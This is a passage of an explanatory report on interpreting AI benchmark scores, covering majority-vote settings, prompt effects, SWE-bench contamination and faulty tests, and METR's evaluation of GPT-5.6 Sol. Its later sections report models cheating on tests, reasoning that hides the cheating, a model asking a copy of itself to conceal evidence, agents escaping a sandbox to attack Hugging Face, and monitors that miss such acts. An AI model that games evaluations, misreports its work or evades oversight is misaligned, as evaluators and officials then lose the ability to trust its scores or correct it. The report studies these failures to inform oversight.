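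The xAI post gave the setting, "cons@64", but most readers would not know the term, and the post did not explain that the model had attempted every question 64 times. Such a score is a legitimate measure of what the model can do for someone willing to pay for 64 attempts, but it doesn't show that the model is better than a rival that was given one attempt per question.

Google had made a similar comparison in December 2023, when it launched Gemini Ultra. It announced that the model scored 90.0% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from 32 reasoned attempts per question and a form of majority vote, while GPT-4 had answered each question once, after seeing five sample questions with their answers. Google's technical report also gave results under matching conditions. With GPT-4's method, Gemini Ultra scored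 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. With Gemini's method, GPT-4 scored 87.3%, which reduced Gemini Ultra's lead from 3.6 percentage points to 2.7.

### How much the prompt matters

Even with one attempt per question, the wording and layout of the prompt can change a score. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed how sensitive early language models were to layout. When they changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing, capital letters and punctuation between parts of a question, the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points on a single task.

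Asking a model to reason step by step usually has a more predictable effect. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI used such a prompt when it launched GPT-4o in 2024. The model scored 88.7% on MMLU with step-by-step reasoning and 87.2% without it. OpenAI's chart compared the higher score with those of rivals that had answered without step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8%, so 1.5 points of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead came from the prompt. The caption disclosed the method for GPT-4o but not the different method for its rivals. Step-by-step prompts can also lower scores, as they often did for PaLM, an older Google model.

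Testers still haven't agreed on standard prompts. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI compared four popular software packages for running benchmarks and found that they use different prompts for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also use different values for "temperature", which controls how random a model's word choices are. In tests where a model uses tools over many steps, Epoch AI found that the scaffold has a huge effect, especially on weaker models. It also found that bugs and instability in the services through which testers reach a model were the largest source of errors.

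When ARC Prize tested o3 at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the missing answers as failures would have lowered the score to 30%. The early answers were mostly to easier puzzles, so the 82% overstated the model's performance, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. Epoch AI, by contrast, has sometimes counted missing answers as wrong. In one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, it did this for 21 of 290 problems because the connection kept failing, even after at least ten retries. The model scored 10%, and leaving those problems out would have raised this by less than a point. Independent scores can therefore contain errors too, and officials should ask independent testers the same questions they ask developers.

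### Where developers' scores hold up

Developers and independent testers often agree on a model's score. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had published none, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
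|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting. The list includes Meta, OpenAI and xAI, whose headline claims on other tests misled people. The result for Llama 4 Maverick suggests that Meta's ordinary benchmark scores were sound, even though the model's LMArena rating came from a different version.

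Epoch AI's own scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so it could detect only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. It would miss a two-point gain that a developer got by choosing a favorable prompt. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but with so few models, this could easily be chance.

The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much prompts matter for newer models. If developers' prompts differed from Epoch AI's as much as the standard packages differ from one another, the effect on this test was at most a few points, far less than the swings of 2023. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer without tools, so a scaffold can add little. The test is also old, and Epoch AI considers it "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Agreement on GPQA is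 a reason to trust developers' arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about their results on long tasks with tools, where testers have many more choices to make.

### Astra's changing scores

Settings still had a large effect in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September and found that several scores had changed within hours. For ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from ARC Prize, a draft for journalists listed 98.6% and the live post listed 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Both of ARC Prize's scores are accurate measurements of the same model, and both beat every other public model's score, but a reader who saw only the higher one would think the test was solved.

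Some of the revisions were smaller than they look. The second version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. The announcement first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% (36 correct answers), then at 78% (32), and later at 83% (34). Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". Its post also carried a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort", so each figure came from whichever reasoning level did best. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, found that the system card did not always give such details. It did not state the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of how often a model makes things up. During the revisions, Astra's error rate on this test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%.

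One of the changes concerned a dangerous ability. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, a score of 5.5% on its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and then raised it to 11.5%. It later considered restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The 5.5% score is the relevant one for customers comparing products, but an official who wants to know how dangerous the model could be also needs the 11.5% score and the settings that produced it.

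## SWE-bench: contaminated questions and faulty grading

The questions and answers in SWE-bench, the best-known test of programming ability, were on the internet before the benchmark existed, whereas Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's questions secret. SWE-bench's automatic grader also rejects some correct work and accepts some incomplete work. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the most popular version of SWE-bench and recommended a replacement. It retracted that recommendation less than five months later.

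### Public repairs and hidden tests

Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each of its 2,294 tasks begins with an issue, a user's report of a fault or a missing feature. A programmer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the project that contained the repair and new tests. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code to solve the problem without seeing the tests.

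The grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after the original repair, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else. The model must pass every test to get credit. This grading is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular repair, and a different repair that works just as well can fail.

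OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a user complains that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires the repaired code to display a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model can't see. To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. It published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original. Easier tasks explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had understated the model's ability.

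### What 59.4% refers to

By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of why progress had slowed. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

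The most common flaw was tests that were too narrow. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad. In one case, a programmer had fixed three problems in a single pull request, and the benchmark described only one of them to the model but tested for all three.

The audit's 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a model had failed them, which is where faulty tests are most likely to be. It doesn't show that most of the benchmark was broken, though news of the audit could easily give that impression.

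| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Test too wide | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

Comparing the figure with models' scores would have exposed the misreading. If 59.4% of the whole benchmark had been impossible, no model could have scored above 41%, but the best had already scored 80.9%.

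The correct figure leaves 418 of the 500 tasks, which implies a ceiling of 83.6%. The best model's score of 80.9% is about 404 tasks. If no model could pass the flawed tasks, the best one had solved about 97% of the rest, and a better model could gain less than three points. Small differences in how developers run the test matter when so few points remain. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that some developers leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their systems, and that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks instead of 500.

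Later models scored above this ceiling. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system cards lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. A score of 95.0% means passing 475 of the 500 tasks, so even if Fable 5 passed all 418 of the others, it also passed at least 57 of the 82 that the engineers considered flawed. Perhaps the engineers were too strict, or the model guessed the unstated details from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill. It may also have remembered the original repairs from training, or found them during the test, as some models do. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, so an official who sees a score above a known ceiling should ask for transcripts of the model's work on the flawed tasks.

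The 16.4% is also a minimum. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it would have missed most tests that are too easy to pass.

### Probing what a model remembers

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, information it had picked up in training.

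To see how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models recalled material from some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code that the repair had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an issue and its repair from little more than the task's identification number.

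So all three developers had trained on at least some of the material, but the probe doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, draws on earlier experiments to distinguish memorizing a test item from exploiting it, since a model can memorize an answer it could have worked out anyway. The fix Gemini recalled changes a character or two in each of two nearly identical lines, and a capable model could easily have found it. Memorization helped much more in the "edit_only" task because the issue left out something the tests required. Faulty tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, and OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

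Some answers that seem memorized may be good guesses. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models in an earlier study correctly named the file that needed repair up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark. Measuring recall therefore requires comparing a model's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on material it is unlikely to have seen as often.

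### How many points contamination adds

The most direct way to measure how much contamination inflates scores is to contaminate a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, nearly 11 points above the clean copy's 42.5%. Accidental contamination might add less, because the contamination in this experiment was heavy.

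Such gains can reflect no improvement in ability at all. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained very small models on text that included copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply with about 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, the same as for models not trained on the test.

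Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to check for contamination, but they can rewrite the test. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. The fault and the tests stayed the same. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with GPT-5.4-mini dropping from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues had almost no effect by itself.

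To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks that programmers had created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as before, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference small enough to be masked by chance. The 14.4-point drop was measured on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

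The disguise removes useful knowledge as well as memorized answers. The benchmark's projects include Django, a very popular tool for building websites, and a model that knows Django well will be better at fixing it for a customer. The 6 to 14 points therefore measure familiarity with the code, which includes more than memorized answers.

Another method is to separate the tasks a model may have seen from the rest, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Developers sometimes do this themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing a model's repair with the original can mislead, because the model may arrive at the same repair by reasoning, or remember the idea and write it differently.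 It instead checks whether the model can complete rare fragments of a project's code, which suggests that the project was in its training data, and whether the repair was still in the project when the model's training data ended.

For most of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025, this left 174 tasks that were probably clean. The entries scored 4 to 8 percentage points lower on these than on all 500, but the clean set has a larger share of harder tasks, and adjusting for that reduces the difference to roughly 2 to 5 points. The more alarming figure in the paper's abstract, a fall of "more than 20%" on medium-difficulty tasks, is a relative decline, and on SWE-bench Verified it is based on at most 25 clean tasks. One entry solved 14 of all 42 medium-difficulty tasks (33%) and 6 of the 25 clean ones (24%), so solving two more clean tasks would have nearly closed the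 gap.

Wu and colleagues also found that contamination matters less for newer models. Excluding suspect tasks lowered a 2023 model's score by 42.5% in relative terms and a 2025 model's by about 5%. Contamination therefore probably added a few points to the leading scores of 2025. That is enough to change the order of close rivals but far too little to explain the rise from 33% to 80%, which came mainly from models becoming much better at programming.

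### Keeping questions out of training data

Benchmark designers can also try to prevent contamination, for example by using fresh questions. SWE-rebench continuously collects tasks from GitHub, so it can test a model on issues that appeared after the model's release. The questions become public immediately, so they are fresh only for models that already exist. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes another approach, used by DeepSWE, whose designers wrote 113 new tasks and never added the solutions to the public projects. With so few tasks, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

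Designers can also put a canary string, a unique marker, in the benchmark's files so that developers can find and remove those files before training. This works only if developers filter for the marker, and it fails when somebody copies a question without it. Searching for matching text won't catch a paraphrase. SWE-bench has a more basic problem, which is that the original issues and repairs are on GitHub without the marker. OpenAI also recommends password protection, but this can't hide what is already public.

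A private test set gives the best protection, provided that the code in it was never public. SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has 731 public tasks, 858 that Scale AI holds back, and 276 from code that it bought from startups (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The public projects have "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on them. People also wrote a list of requirements for each task, including the names of functions where the tests depended on them, to avoid failures like the one over "get_annotation".

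GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the startups' code. Contamination might explain some of this gap, but the startups' code may also be harder. An official could ask a developer for its model's score on the held-back set, which would be a better comparison because Scale AI designed it to resemble the public set.

### The replacement was also faulty

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Its memory probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there than in the old benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. The announcement did not mention any audit of the new benchmark's tests, although faulty tests were one of OpenAI's two objections to the old benchmark. An official with no programming knowledge could have asked whether OpenAI had done one.

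OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, examined the public tasks in Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. The best scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though some of that increase may come from different test settings, since the best models in Scale AI's own paper had already reached about 43%. OpenAI used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

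OpenAI summarized this as about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The 30% applies to all of SWE-Bench Pro, whereas the 59.4% from February applied to only part of SWE-bench Verified. The matching figure for all of SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, so the replacement seems to have had the larger share of broken tasks, though the comparison is rough because the audits used different methods.

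Many of the flaws were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks had vague or misleading descriptions. These flaws make a model look less capable than it is. The audit also found tests that checked too little to catch incomplete repairs, which make a model look more capable than it is. The agents' review flagged 4.1% of the benchmark for such tests, and the engineers flagged 9.4%.

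### What a score of 80.3% can mean

A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes and 144 failures. The table shows what follows from each of the two reviews if each broken task is counted under its main flaw.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tests that accept incomplete repairs | 30 | 69 |
| Other flaws, which mostly reject good repairs | 170 | 180 |
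| Highest possible score if nobody can pass the tasks with other flaws | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Possible pass rate on the sound tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

The score of 80.3% is above both ceilings, so the model must have passed at least 26 tasks that the agents judged unfair, or 36 by the engineers' count. As with SWE-bench Verified, it could have guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required.

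The last row gives the range of possible pass rates on the 482 tasks that work properly. The lower limit, 70%, assumes that the model passed all 249 tasks the engineers considered broken, which leaves only 338 passes on the working tasks. The upper limit, 100%, assumes that the model passed every working task and failed only broken ones. Both extremes are unlikely, but both are consistent with the headline score. OpenAI could replace the range with a single number by publishing the model's results on the working tasks alone.

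If all 69 tests that the engineers found too lenient had accepted incomplete work, the model's real success rate would be 70.9%, about nine points below its score. Tests that reject good repairs could distort the score more. This flaw affects 180 tasks, and the model failed only 144, so it is possible that none of its failures came from a lack of ability.

A benchmark with many bad tasks can still rank models correctly if the flaws affect every model equally, but the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro apparently affected some models more than others. The Decoder reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped it from a combined index of coding ability in June 2026, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. When the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

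### Coding scores in safety decisions

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which models need stronger safeguards. In 2024 the framework had a risk category for models that can act on their own, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for that category's "medium" level. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI wrote that such results "inform OpenAI's deployment and safety decisions". Others have relied on the same scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the nonprofit added the benchmark to its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions".

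When safeguards depend on a benchmark score, tests that reject correct solutions are more dangerous than errors that inflate the score. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified. If faulty tests really did cap scores at 83.6%, no model could trigger those safeguards, however capable it was. Contamination and lenient tests raise scores instead, and might trigger the safeguards too early. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, leaving a score that is right by accident.

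An official who receives such a score should ask how many tasks somebody has checked for errors and how those tasks were chosen. A developer that checks only its model's failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient, so it should also check a random sample of passes. The official should then ask for the score on sound tasks and on tasks that appeared after the model's training ended. An official can spot a misunderstood percentage or a score above its ceiling by reading the model report, but somebody has to inspect the tasks themselves to find a hidden test that expects two spaces instead of one.

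## GPT-5.6 Sol: one test, three results, because of cheating

Cheating had led one research firm to drop SWE-Bench Pro. It caused a bigger problem in June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of its ability was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

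### What a time horizon measures

These figures are time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total.

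METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's time horizon is h hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR chooses the h and b that best fit all the runs, so every run affects the estimate, including runs on tasks much shorter or longer than h.

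A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, so it isn't 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the material, so somebody who already knows the project may need much less time for a two-hour task.

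Time horizons became famous because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced them, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also found that a model's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In a METR note (2026), a researcher who worked on the paper wrote that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The researcher added that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The estimates are uncertain mainly because there are too few long tasks, which are expensive to write and to time. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours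 were unreliable.

### Three rules for the same runs

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited written reasoning and its final checkpoint, so METR avoided the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, whose score belonged to another version. According to the summary that METR (2026) published on 26 June, the model cheated in some runs, for example by obtaining information about hidden tests or finding hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold.

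METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. This time it also calculated the result under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every seven months, models would take more than two and a half years to improve that much. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

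An example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose Arden, the imaginary model from the start of this report, attempts 50 tasks once each, ten at each of five lengths, and the grader passes every attempt in which Arden cheats.

| Human working time | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 |
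| 8 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If the cheating runs count as failures, Arden's success rate falls steadily from 90% on one-hour tasks to 10% on 16-hour tasks, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at 4 hours.

If the cheated runs count as successes, Arden passes 90% of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the two-hour tasks and 70% of everything longer. Its success rate never falls close to 50%, so the horizon has to be estimated by extending the curve beyond the longest task. The curve is nearly flat and reaches 50% only at about 76 hours, almost five times the length of the longest task. The estimate is also very unstable. If Arden had cheated to pass just one of the three 16-hour tasks that it honestly failed, the estimate would jump from 76 hours to more than 600.

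Discarding the cheating runs gives a horizon of nearly 7 hours, but it leaves only four of the ten runs on 16-hour tasks, and only one of those succeeded. METR's real data had a more serious gap, because discarding the cheating runs left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheats as failures is correct if the model would have failed all those tasks, and counting them as successes is correct if it would have solved them all. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well on them as on other tasks of the same length. That is doubtful, since a model may be more likely to cheat when it can't find a solution. But it may also cheat on a task it could solve because cheating is quicker, and the run doesn't show which happened.

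METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of what the model could do. Two are far above the 16-hour limit. The third, 11.3 hours, is below it, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and the estimate would be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The standard rule can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, which matters for a safety decision. A customer has more reason to accept the rule, since a program that passes its tests but doesn't work is of no use.

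### What METR concluded without a score

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

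This evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been. The scores came from the developer, and a trend describes how fast models have usually improved, so it can't rule out an unusually large jump. But the conclusion is also fairly modest, because even a 71-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be a long way from automating a research laboratory. Those tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, while research involves choosing which problems to study and judging results that no program can check.

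Later evidence supports this. In November METR published a new version of its time horizon plot with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks should make high estimates depend less on extending the curve, but they don't stop a model from cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of the METR post behind that news, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

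METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model had cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed, partly because it monitored the model's use inside the company and did not train the model to make its written reasoning look better. METR reasoned that methods that caught this would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR acknowledged that if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have either improved or learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't settle which explanation is right, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

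OpenAI disclosed the problem in its system card, which R&D World quotes as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports from the card that, in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from the work of OpenAI's employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. An official can't use that rate to correct a test score, because it describes behavior in ordinary work and cheating in tests may be far more common.

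### How often models cheat, and how often anyone notices

The UK's AISI studied cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within the part of the system that the rules allow it to attack. AISI counted any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models it studied tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

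| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had as many runs, the margin of error on the difference between two OpenAI models is about 4 percentage points, so their order could be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

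*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) has an accurate headline, but it would also be accurate if each model had cheated only once. The cheating rates, which count attempts, are more informative. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has raised any score they have published.

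AISI calls the rates lower bounds because its method of finding cheating may have missed some. Another AI model read through each run and flagged suspicious actions. AISI refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified, to see how much it missed. This test can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that no person has noticed.

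When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but called it permitted, which may have been an honest misunderstanding of the rules. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they had cheated. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

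Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

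By December 2026 the differences between models were much larger than in AISI's study. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results are imprecise, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but imprecision can't explain differences this large. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to developers.

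These rates can't be carried over to another test, partly because tests define cheating differently. Gray Swan's definition includes careless shortcuts in office work. In one of its scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The rate also depends on the opportunities to cheat. The research institute MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. An official who wants to know if cheating affected a particular score needs the rate on that test.

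### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this at the top of its summary and explained the terms in a footnote. The two organizations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information.

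But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". An official who reads a favorable outside evaluation conducted under such terms can't tell whether an unfavorable one would have been published. The published text does not flatter OpenAI, which suggests that the company did not use this right to protect its image.

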